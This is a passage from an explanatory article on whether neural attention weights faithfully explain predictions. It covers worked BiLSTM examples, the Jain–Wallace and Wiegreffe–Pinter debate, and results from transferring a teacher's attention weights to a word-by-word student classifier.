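# Attention transfer as a test of faithfulness: guiding simpler models with a trained network's attention

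## Attention weights, teachers and students, and the meaning of faithful

Many neural networks that process text or images use attention, which computes a weighted average of a list of vectors, one for each word or image patch. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the network computes new ones for every input. Since each word has one weight, developers often display the weights as a heat map over the text and present the words with the largest weights as the reason for the output.

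Attention transfer tests that reading. An experimenter uses the attention weights of a trained network, the teacher, to train a second, usually simpler model, the student. The student's results show how useful the weights are outside the network that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, ran such a test on text classifiers during a dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, applied the idea to image models. Weights that the experimenter imposes on a student are called guide weights. In a looser variant, attention distillation, the student computes its own weights, and an extra penalty during training pulls them towards the teacher's.

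### A classifier with one attention layer

The early experiments used a small text classifier that decides, for example, whether a film review is positive or negative. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied a version that first turns each word into a vector, which has 300 numbers in most of the paper's models. A bidirectional long short-term memory network (BiLSTM) then processes these vectors. An LSTM processes the text one word at a time, updating a running vector at each step. A BiLSTM runs one LSTM from the start of the text and another from the end, and joins their two vectors at each word to form the hidden state $h_i$ of word $i$.

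The attention layer gives each hidden state a score, using a matrix $W$ and a vector $v$ that the network learns in training:

$$e_i = v^\top \tanh(W h_i)$$

A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which then combine the hidden states into a single vector:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

The output layer takes the dot product of $h_\alpha$ and a learned vector $\theta$, then applies a sigmoid to get a probability: $\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$.

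This form of scoring, additive attention, comes from machine translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced it in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* so that a translation network would no longer have to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector. Their score also used a query $q$ describing the state of the translation so far, which gives $e_i = v^\top \tanh(W_h h_i + W_q q)$. The weights therefore changed with every word produced. When their network translated "the man" as "l'homme", the weights for "l'" covered both English words, which makes sense because the French article depends on the noun. A classifier with a single text has no such query. Bastings and Filippova (2020) explain in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that $q$ then becomes another trained parameter or drops out, as in the classifier formula above.

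The three-word review "a dull film" can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose hidden states have two components, $W$ leaves them unchanged, $v = (-2, 1)$, and $\theta = (3, 1)$. The score for "dull" is then $-2\tanh(-1) + \tanh(0.5) = 1.523 + 0.462 = 1.985$.

| Word | Hidden state | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0.5) | 0.462 | 1.59 | 0.14 |
| dull | (−1, 0.5) | 1.985 | 7.28 | 0.64 |
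| film | (−0.5, 0) | 0.924 | 2.52 | 0.22 |

The weighted sum is $h_\alpha = (-0.75, 0.39)$. The output layer computes $3 \times (-0.75) + 0.39 = -1.86$, which gives a probability of 0.135 that the review is positive. A heat map of this prediction would shade "dull" darkest.

Real inputs were longer. Jain and Wallace's texts averaged 19 tokens (words or punctuation marks) in one set of film-review sentences, 179 in full reviews from the website IMDB, and more than 2,000 in one set of hospital discharge summaries. Whatever the length, a two-class prediction depends only on the number $\theta \cdot h_\alpha$. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that many different sets of weights can produce the same number, and this comes up in all the later arguments.

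### Self-attention in transformers

The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation, does without the LSTM. It stacks layers in which every position of the input attends to the others. Each position computes three vectors from its current hidden state by multiplying it with three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives the score between them, and the weights then average the values. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

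$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of components in each key. Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products tend to grow with $d_k$, and large scores push the softmax into a region where training barely changes it.

For a text of $n$ tokens, the softmax produces an $n \times n$ table of weights, called an attention map, in which every row sums to one. Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The encoder of the original transformer had six layers of eight heads, so a single sentence produced 48 attention maps, whereas the BiLSTM classifier produces one row of weights. After the attention step, each layer applies the same small feed-forward network to every position, independently of the others.

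A transformer thus keeps two kinds of work apart. Attention moves information between positions, and everything else processes one position at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, make the same cut inside a single head. If $x_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$ and $A$ the attention map, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

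The map $A$ determines where a head gets information, while the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what it moves and in what form. This separation lets an experimenter transfer attention between transformers. In a procedure called attention copy, the student takes $A$ from the teacher but learns its own $W_V$, $W_O$ and feed-forward networks.

The separation is exact only within a single layer. The maps of later layers depend on hidden states that the teacher's earlier layers produced, so a copied map can contain results of the teacher's other computations, such as the location of an object in an image.

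### What a weight attaches to

A heat map shows each attention weight over a word, but the network multiplies the weight by that word's hidden state, which can contain information from other words. In the worked example, "film" is a neutral word, but its hidden state has a negative first component, as it might if the forward LSTM had carried over information from "dull". If all the attention is moved to "film", the output layer computes −1.5, a probability of 0.182. The prediction stays negative, and someone reading the heat map would conclude that "film" was the reason.

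Bahdanau and colleagues designed their encoder so that the vector for each word summarises the words before and after it, with most emphasis on the nearest. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing of information across words explained their own results. They compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. On IMDB reviews, the average rank correlation (0 for no correspondence, 1 for a perfect one) was 0.37 with the BiLSTM and about 0.65 with an encoder that processes each word alone.

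Transformers mix information from different words at every layer. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each hidden state in BERT, a 12-layer language model. A token's median contribution to the hidden state at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor in 30% of cases. Even so, a simple learned transformation could match 93% of last-layer hidden states to the right input token. Most hidden states in BERT can therefore still be matched to their own token, even though most of their content comes from other tokens. This may be why heat maps look sensible even where they mislead.

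Later work on language models found an extreme case in punctuation. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, then set chosen hidden states to zero. In five of the twelve layers of GPT-2, accuracy stayed high when they kept only the hidden states of full stops and question marks, and collapsed when they zeroed only those. The same held in one of 24 layers of a DeepSeek model and in no layer of Google's Gemma. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, report that deleting articles, commas and other minor words lowered scores on two benchmarks, even when the deleted words were irrelevant. A large weight on a full stop may therefore mean that the model is drawing on the whole sentence before it.

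Even if each hidden state held only its own word, a head's output might still not determine its attention weights. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has clearly more tokens than a head's value vectors have components (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of attention weights generally give exactly the same output. A hundred vectors of 64 numbers, for example, are linearly dependent, so weight can shift among them without changing the weighted sum. This equivalence depends on the teacher's value vectors. A student that learns different value vectors will generally respond differently to two such sets of weights, so a transfer test can distinguish sets that give the same output in the teacher.

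### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. A heat map that highlights "dull" is plausible, but whether it is faithful depends on how the network reached its output. They warn of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made that prediction.

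An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with its help because they would trust the sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model and so must fail somewhere, which makes a single counterexample easy to find and not very informative.

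Researchers cannot observe a network's reasoning directly and compare an explanation with it, so they use proxies such as attention transfer. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the proxies rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

### Two distances

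Most of the experiments compare two things, what a model predicts and where its attention goes, and each has its own measure. Total variation distance (TVD) compares predictions. For two probability distributions over the possible answers it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

The distance runs from 0 to 1. Moving all the attention to "film" in the example changed the probabilities of positive and negative from (0.135, 0.865) to (0.182, 0.818), a distance of $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.047 + 0.047)$, or about 0.05. In text classification, Jain and Wallace counted two predictions as equivalent if they differed by no more than 0.01.

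Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares attention weights. It measures how far each of two distributions lies from their average $\bar\alpha = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}[\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar\alpha] + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}[\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar\alpha], \qquad \text{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The original weights in the example were (0.14, 0.64, 0.22) and the altered ones (0, 0, 1), with an average of (0.07, 0.32, 0.61). The two KL terms come to 0.316 and 0.494, so the divergence is 0.405. The maximum is $\ln 2$, about 0.693, for texts of any length. Two sets of weights reach it when no position has nonzero weight in both.

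Equal weights of one third on each word have a divergence of only 0.051 from the original weights, but they raise the probability of a positive review to 0.237, a total variation distance of 0.10. The smaller change in attention has the larger effect on the prediction. The divergence compares weights position by position and does not depend on what the hidden states contain, so moving weight from "dull" to a neighbour whose hidden state also carries its meaning counts as much as moving it to an unrelated word.

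### What a transfer test can ask

The simplest test is whether the teacher's attention weights help another model do the task. The experimenter scores the student against the correct answers and compares it with the same student trained with other attention weights, or with none. If the student scores higher with the teacher's weights, they carry information about the task that a different model can use. The student may still make quite different mistakes from the teacher.

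An experimenter can also test whether the student keeps the teacher's predictions, including the wrong ones, by measuring agreement, the share of unseen inputs on which the two give the same answer. This is closer to explaining the teacher, but inferring faithfulness from agreement requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature relies on this assumption. Models that agree on every test input for different reasons would violate it.

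In both cases the student is given its attention weights, which leaves their origin unexplained. A third question is therefore whether a simpler mechanism can compute the attention itself. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why this matters. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku received a text that mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", and it continued with "Sally". Earlier analysis had shown that the model attended to the first "Sally", but not why it attended there and nowhere else. The researchers broke the attention scores down into interactions between recognisable features of the hidden states. They found that the heads responsible responded to names in general and, separately, to names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed the aunt-and-uncle feature at "Sally", in the part of those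 heads that computes the attention scores, the model produced generic aunt names instead.

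## Checking that the teacher's attention matters

A transfer test is informative only if the teacher's output depended on its attention weights. If the teacher would have given the same answers with any other weights, we learn nothing about the teacher when a student does badly with its weights, and a student that does well may be using information the teacher did not need. Experimenters therefore have reason to check for this dependence first. Most of the available checks come from a 2019 dispute over text classifiers like the one described above, a BiLSTM with one attention layer.

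Jain and Wallace set out two expectations for a faithful attention heat map. Words with large attention weights should also rank high on other measures of importance, and moving the attention to different words should change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, they argued, the altered heat map is as plausible an explanation as the original. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

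### Agreement with other measures of importance

Their rank correlation was Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in a text that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The IMDB average of 0.37 with the BiLSTM means that attention and gradients order just over two thirds of word pairs the same way, and the average of about 0.65 with the word-by-word encoder means that they agree on more than four fifths. Agreement was weakest on newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, where τ averaged 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes.

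Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradients, so a word that affects the output mainly by drawing attention away from other words would look unimportant. They also used a measure without this problem, leave-one-out, which deletes a word and records how much the prediction changes. Its correlation with attention on IMDB was even lower, about 0.30.

In a long review most words have tiny weights, and their order is largely noise, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace accepted this but pointed out that noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, yet on nearly every dataset those two measures agreed with each other better than either did with attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who disputed much else in the paper, found this argument convincing. It is weakened by a later comparison by Neely and colleagues (2021), described in the survey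 *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), in which several established explanation methods agreed only slightly with one another. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence against attention, because no one knows which measure is right. The contrast between the two encoders is more useful, since it fits the suspicion that the BiLSTM's mixing of words causes the low correlation.

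### Moving the weights around

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace took a trained classifier, kept its hidden states fixed, and shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times for each text. They recorded the median change in the prediction, which was close to zero for many texts even though the original weights were concentrated on a few words.

They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. With $\alpha$ for the original weights and $\alpha'$ for the new ones, the problem is

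$$\max_{\alpha'}\ \text{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\alpha'), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le 0.01$$

For many texts, the search found attention weights whose divergence from the original was close to the maximum of 0.69. Jain and Wallace's main example is a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The original attention fell mostly on "waste", but the search found weights that fell mostly on "was" and gave the same probability. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either as the reason is misleading.

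The review "a dull film" from the worked example shows why such weights are easy to find. The output layer turns the three hidden states into the numbers 0.5, −2.5 and −1.5, and the prediction depends only on their weighted average, which was −1.86. Weights of 0 on "a", 0.36 on "dull" and 0.64 on "film" also give −1.86, so the output stays the same, but the heat map would now shade "film" darkest. The weights on three words can vary in only one direction without changing the weighted average, while those on the 179 words of an IMDB review of average length can vary in 177 independent directions.

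Shuffling is a harder test to pass by accident, because nobody chooses the new weights to preserve the output. In "a dull film", the five other orderings of the weights change the probability by a median of 0.10, compared with 0.006 in the "waste" review. Part of that gap comes from the sigmoid, which flattens near 0 and 1. Raising the probability from 0.010 to 0.016 requires a change of about 0.5 in the weighted average, and the same change would raise the probability for "a dull film" from 0.135 to 0.20. Small changes in very confident predictions therefore make the weights look less important than they are, so it is worth comparing the averages before the sigmoid too.

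The hidden states probably explain the rest. If they were all the same vector, every set of attention weights would produce the same average. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) measured how similar the hidden states of LSTM classifiers are, using conicity, the average cosine similarity between a text's hidden states and their mean. Conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets, while independent random vectors scored much lower, in several cases close to zero.

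Attention did matter for some predictions on the Diabetes dataset, where the task is to decide from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient has diabetes. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal, and the search for alternative weights found only ones close to the original. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words act as strong evidence for the disease, so the prediction changes sharply when attention moves away from them. Summaries of patients without the diagnosis contain no such evidence, and the weights could change with little effect on the output. A shuffling test can therefore give different results for two classes within one model, and a teacher may be suitable for a transfer experiment on only some of its inputs.

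### Removing the largest weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They ignored the input words and tested only whether the weights rank the hidden states by their importance to the output layer. Their main models used two levels of attention, over the words in each sentence and then over the sentences, and sorted texts into five or ten classes. They set the largest sentence weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the output layer again. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight.

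Removing the largest attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But across four datasets, only 7.6% to 12.2% of texts changed predicted class when the largest weight was removed and not when the random one was. For 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, neither removal changed the class, even though the models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

An attention weight can affect the prediction even if removing it doesn't change the predicted class. In the worked example, removing "dull" raises the probability of a positive review from 0.135 to 0.33, a large change that still leaves the review classified as negative. The class may also stay the same because the text repeats information. Serrano and Smith give the example of a question about sport in which any of several sentences would be enough to identify the topic. The model may have relied on the sentence with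 the largest weight and still have been able to identify the topic without it.

They therefore kept removing attention weights, largest first, until the class changed, and counted the removals. A good ranking should need few. They compared attention with a ranking by gradients, which measure how much a small change in each attention weight affects the model's decision. In every model with a context-mixing encoder, the texts where gradients needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. This is stronger evidence than the single removals, since repetition in the text hinders both rankings equally. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, and classes changed after far fewer removals. The BiLSTM-like encoders had apparently spread the evidence over many hidden states.

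A later result looks more favourable. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) estimated the mutual information between hidden states and outputs (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other). They pooled the hidden states with the largest weight in each text, then those with the second largest, and so on, and checked whether mutual information fell in the same order. For a BiLSTM with additive attention, the weighted rank correlation averaged 0.92. When they trained the rest of the model around fixed attention weights, the correlation dropped on every dataset, by more than 1 on some, so the attention layer had learned to pick out informative states. Because the states were pooled, this finding applies to whole datasets, not to the weights in any one text. It also fits Serrano and Smith's results,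 because a hidden state can be informative about the output even when a dozen others contain the same information.

### Whether altered weights are rival explanations

One of Wiegreffe and Pinter's two objections to the search for alternative weights is that a trained part of the model computes the attention weights from the hidden states, and the other parts learned to work with what it produces. Jain and Wallace bypassed that computation and chose new weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any model would produce those weights. They had themselves allowed that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce them. According to Bibal and colleagues, Ju and colleagues (2021) took the objection further and held that a network with altered weights no longer counts as a trained model.

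This objection refutes the claim that the "was" heat map explains the review as well as the "waste" heat map does. The model did attend to "waste", and nothing suggests it could have attended to "was". But the objection does not show that the original heat map is faithful. If the output layer would have returned 0.01 for almost any weights, then attending to "waste" made little difference to the prediction, however the model came to do so. Shuffling the weights measures that difference directly, whether or not another model could have produced the shuffled weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether one could by training a complete model to attend elsewhere across a whole dataset.

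Their other objection is that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". A second set of weights that leads to the same prediction does not make the first explanation false. If a review calls a film both boring and badly acted, either reason is enough to classify the review as negative, and a heat map that shows only one is incomplete but accurate. Jain and Wallace preferred that a model highlight all the reasons in such a case, but accepted that others might be satisfied with one sufficient reason.

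How much alternative explanations matter depends on what the heat map is for. If it only needs to be plausible, they are harmless. If it is meant to be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that it makes sense to demand a single explanation, or a few closely related ones. Sarthak Jain and Sarah Wiegreffe later discussed the dispute in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). In it, Jain's side accepts that several valid causes can exist, but questions whether attention reveals which one the model used. The critics have the stronger argument here. The "was" weights may well work because the hidden state at "was", like the one at "film" in the worked example, contains the negative tone of other words, and the attention weights alone cannot show this.

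Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace's argument depends on the assumption that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, so very different heat maps for one decision count against the method. Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument depends more on the assumption, described above, that models with the same predictions reason alike. Neither assumption has been proved, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments.

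### Retraining with uniform weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter's most practical contribution was a baseline that the earlier work lacked. They trained the same BiLSTM classifier with its attention fixed at equal weights for every word, and compared it with the normal model on six datasets. They scored both models by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases the model finds.

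| Dataset | Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | diagnosis in a discharge summary | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | chronic or acute anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB | positive or negative film review | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | positive or negative sentence from a review | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
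| AG News | world or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

On the last three datasets, learned attention added almost nothing. The 20 Newsgroups test set has only 334 posts, so a gap of 0.008 amounts to about three posts. The paper doesn't report how much these scores vary across training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets from their later experiments, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept SST as a borderline case.

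The table also changes how much weight some earlier evidence deserves, because it suggests that some of the worst results for attention came from tasks that hardly needed it. Attention and gradients agreed least on the sports posts, where the classifier hardly needs attention. Equal weights reduced performance most on Diabetes, where Jain and Wallace found attention hard to manipulate for positive cases. The pattern is loose, though, since attention agreed with gradients about as well on AG News as on IMDB.

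Suppose an experimenter used the AG News classifier as a teacher anyway. If a student did no better with the teacher's weights than with equal ones, the weights could be poor, or the task might not need attention weights at all. If the student did better, the weights would be helping it with something the teacher's architecture doesn't need them for, because the BiLSTM has already passed information between words. Neither result would help explain why the teacher made its predictions. Misleading weights might also work well for the student, and a control that used them would then show no contrast with the teacher's weights.

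The equal-weights baseline is limited because retraining lets the rest of the network adapt. With equal weights, a BiLSTM can learn to spread the evidence over all its hidden states. With learned attention, it may concentrate the evidence in a few states and rely on the attention layer to select them. The two models could have the same F1 even though only one depends on its weights. A small drop in F1 therefore shows that the task can be done without learned attention, but only a test on the trained teacher, such as shuffling its weights, can show whether that teacher needs it. A large drop doesn't guarantee that attention matters for every input, either. F1 on the Diabetes data measures success on positive cases, which are the ones where the weights were hard to change without changing the prediction. Running both checks separately for each class covers most of these gaps.

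Tasks with two texts are more promising. Bibal and colleagues report that Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that altering attention weights significantly hurt performance in translation and natural language inference, where one text determines what to look for in the other, but not in the classification of single texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that even in Jain and Wallace's experiments, shuffling the weights did not reliably leave the answers unchanged when the task was answering questions about CNN news articles.

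### Variation between training runs

A divergence of 0.4 between two sets of attention weights is hard to interpret unless we know how much the weights vary between models that weren't trained to differ. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with the same architecture and data but different random seeds, which determine a network's starting values. For each test text, they measured how far these models' attention weights were from the original model's.

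On SST the attention barely changed with the seed, so the large divergences that Jain and Wallace's search found there were well outside the normal range. On the negative Diabetes cases the attention varied widely between seeds, so the search's results there looked much less unusual. Without this comparison, an experimenter could credit a deliberate manipulation with differences that rerunning the training with a new seed would also have produced.

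High variation between seeds weakens the evidence from manipulated weights, but it also means that two ordinary models with similar accuracy can give different heat maps for the same patient. Jain and Wiegreffe acknowledge this second point and count it against using attention as a faithful explanation. That conclusion needs a further assumption, because models trained from different seeds may have learned to rely on different words, in which case each heat map could be faithful to its own model. Either way, a transfer experiment that uses guide weights from one training run tests only that run, and a result about the architecture needs teachers from several seeds.

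### The same checks in transformers

Transformers make these checks harder to run because they produce far more attention weights. Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with 40 layers of 40 heads, produces 160,000 rows of attention weights for an input of 100 tokens. Many heads could be dispensable while a few are essential, so a single result for the whole model may hide important differences between heads.

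*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) tests a close relative of the uniform baseline, a transformer called MixiT whose attention scores stay frozen at random values whatever the input. MixiT handled certain algorithmic tasks but was notably worse than a standard transformer at predicting text, so language modelling passes the check that AG News failed. A second variant froze only the random matrices that produce queries and keys, so its attention was never trained directly but still varied with the input. It came surprisingly close to the standard model. Unlike MixiT, it could form induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. This shows that a model can perform well without trained queries and keys, as long as its attention weights can respond to the input and its other parts can learn to adapt to them.

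Measuring how much each head's attention varies across inputs is a quick first screen. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) ranks a transformer's heads by how much their attention patterns vary over a set of sample texts, then replaces the least variable ones with fixed patterns partway through training before resuming training. A head that attends the same way on every input may still be useful to the model, for instance by always passing on the previous token. But its attention map cannot explain why the model answered one input differently from another, and a student given the map learns nothing from it about any particular text.

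## Guiding a word-by-word classifier with a trained network's attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran a transfer test on Diabetes, Anemia, SST and IMDB, the four datasets where comparison with the uniform baseline had shown that attention made at least some difference. They gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a much simpler classifier that processes each word on its own, and checked whether it did better with those weights than with others.

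### The procedure

1. Train the BiLSTM classifier and its attention layer in the usual way. This is the teacher.
2. Run the teacher on every training and test text and store its attention weights.
3. Build the student by replacing the BiLSTM and the attention layer with a small layer that processes each word's vector separately.
4. Train the student on the correct labels, imposing the stored weights on each text.
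5. Measure the student's F1 on the test texts, again with the stored weights imposed.

If $x_i$ is the vector of word $i$, the student gives each word a score and takes a weighted average of the scores:

$$s_i = \theta \cdot \tanh(U x_i + b), \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i s_i\Big)$$

The student learns $U$, $b$ and $\theta$, while the guide weights $\alpha_i$ come from the teacher and stay fixed. A word has the same score in every text, so only the guide weights can vary with the context.

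Wiegreffe and Pinter compared this student with one that had a uniform guide and one that had its own attention layer, which scored each word separately and was trained with the rest of the student. As a control, they also tried weights from a model trained to attend to different words. Their published code can load the guide weights from another saved model, so other researchers can run the test on their own teachers.

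For the invented review "predictable, never funny", a student might have learned scores of −1 for "predictable", 0 for "never" and 2 for "funny". Uniform weights give an average of 0.33 and a probability of 0.58 that the review is positive, which is wrong. With the same scores but teacher weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the average is −0.3 and the probability falls to 0.43, so the student classifies the review as negative. The student cannot connect "never" with "funny", but a teacher that processes the whole phrase can put little weight on "funny".

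The guide also affects what the student learns. Training adjusts each score in proportion to the gradient of the loss $L$. For the usual cross-entropy loss and a label $y$ of 1 (positive) or 0 (negative), the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i\,(\hat{y} - y)$$

The correct label for the example is negative. With uniform weights, the gradient is 0.19 for each word, so training lowers the scores of "funny" and "predictable" equally, even though "funny" usually appears in good reviews. With the teacher's weights, the gradients are 0.30 for "predictable", 0.04 for "never" and 0.09 for "funny". Over thousands of reviews, the student learns most about the words the teacher attended to. The teacher also processes every test text before the student does, so its weights could contain information about the teacher's answer.

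### Why the student gets no context

Each hidden state in a BiLSTM also contains information from other words, so a heat map can be misleading. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) examined the same kind of classifier and suggested that this happens because nothing in training rewards the network for keeping each hidden state tied to its own word.

A student with its own BiLSTM would mix information between words again, and could adapt until the guide hardly mattered. If it did well, the experimenter wouldn't know whether the guide had picked out useful words or useful hidden states. The word-by-word student avoids both problems. In a talk on the paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter listed three requirements for attention to be a faithful explanation: it must be necessary for good performance, be hard to manipulate, and work out of context.

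The test therefore applies weights that the teacher computed for hidden states to the words themselves, as a heat map does. If the teacher put all its attention on "film" in "a dull film", the student would have to judge the review from that word alone and would do little better than guess. If a student does well across a dataset, the teacher's large weights must often fall on words that are informative by themselves.

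A bad result is harder to interpret. The teacher's attention weights could correctly show which hidden states it relied on and still be useless to the student if the information in those states came from elsewhere in the text. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) proposes a method intended to reduce this mixing of information between words. The method keeps the encoder but multiplies each hidden state by a fixed score for its word as well as by the attention weight.

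### Results

The table gives F1 on the positive class for the student with each guide, and for the LSTM with uniform weights and with its own attention.

| Dataset | Student, uniform guide | Student, self-learned weights | Student, LSTM's weights | LSTM, uniform weights | LSTM, own attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.706 | 0.775 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.899 | 0.938 |
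| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.879 | 0.902 |

On every dataset, the student did best with the LSTM's weights and worst with uniform ones. With the LSTM's weights, it scored within 0.022 of the LSTM on Diabetes and within 0.007 on Anemia and SST. On IMDB, it scored 0.003 higher than the LSTM.

The differences were largest on Diabetes. Only 319 of the 1,614 test patients have the disease, and a classifier that diagnosed everyone with it would have an F1 of 0.33, so the uniform student's 0.404 is close to useless. The same baseline would score 0.78 on Anemia and 0.67 on the two film datasets. The discharge summaries have a mean length of 1,858 tokens, so with equal weights, the few words that indicate diabetes almost disappear in the average. The LSTM does much better with uniform weights because it can copy the evidence from one word into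 many hidden states. SST sentences are so short that one word still has a large effect without any attention, and the best and worst guides were only 0.012 apart.

Most of the improvement on Diabetes came from using learned attention weights rather than uniform ones. The student's own weights raised F1 by 0.295, and replacing them with the LSTM's weights added another 0.054. On IMDB the two gains were closer in size, at 0.025 and 0.017.

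Wiegreffe and Pinter also noted that the student with the LSTM's attention weights beat the LSTM with uniform weights. They took this to suggest that attention matters more on these datasets than the layer that processes the words. The margin on SST is only 0.002, or about three sentences. A bigger problem is that the student's attention weights came from an LSTM that had used context, so the student got some benefit from context as well as attention. The student that learned its own weights is a fairer comparison because it has attention but no context. It beat the uniform LSTM on Anemia and IMDB and fell slightly short on Diabetes and SST, so neither component was clearly more important.

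All these scores compare the student with the correct labels, not with the LSTM's answers. On a balanced dataset like IMDB, F1 is usually close to accuracy, so the student and teacher each misclassified just under 10% of the reviews. Given these scores, they could agree on anywhere from about 81% of the test set, if they failed on entirely different reviews, to more than 99%, if they failed on the same ones.

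Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded from these results that the weights "encode some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent". That is a lot to infer from one additional architecture trained on the same texts. In the talk, they more modestly recommended using guides to judge how words correlate with the output. The experiment supports this use, but whether the weights also faithfully explain the LSTM is a separate question.

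### How firm the differences are

Wiegreffe and Pinter reported one score for each student and dataset, without error bars. Some of the smaller differences could be due to which texts happened to be in the test set. SST has 1,725 test sentences, split almost evenly between the classes. If F1 there is treated as an accuracy of about 0.82, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{1725}} \approx 0.009$$

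The LSTM's weights improved on the self-learned ones by 0.007, or about 12 sentences, which is less than one standard error.

A paired test could be sharper, because both students classified the same sentences. If some sentences are hard for both, part of the chance variation cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

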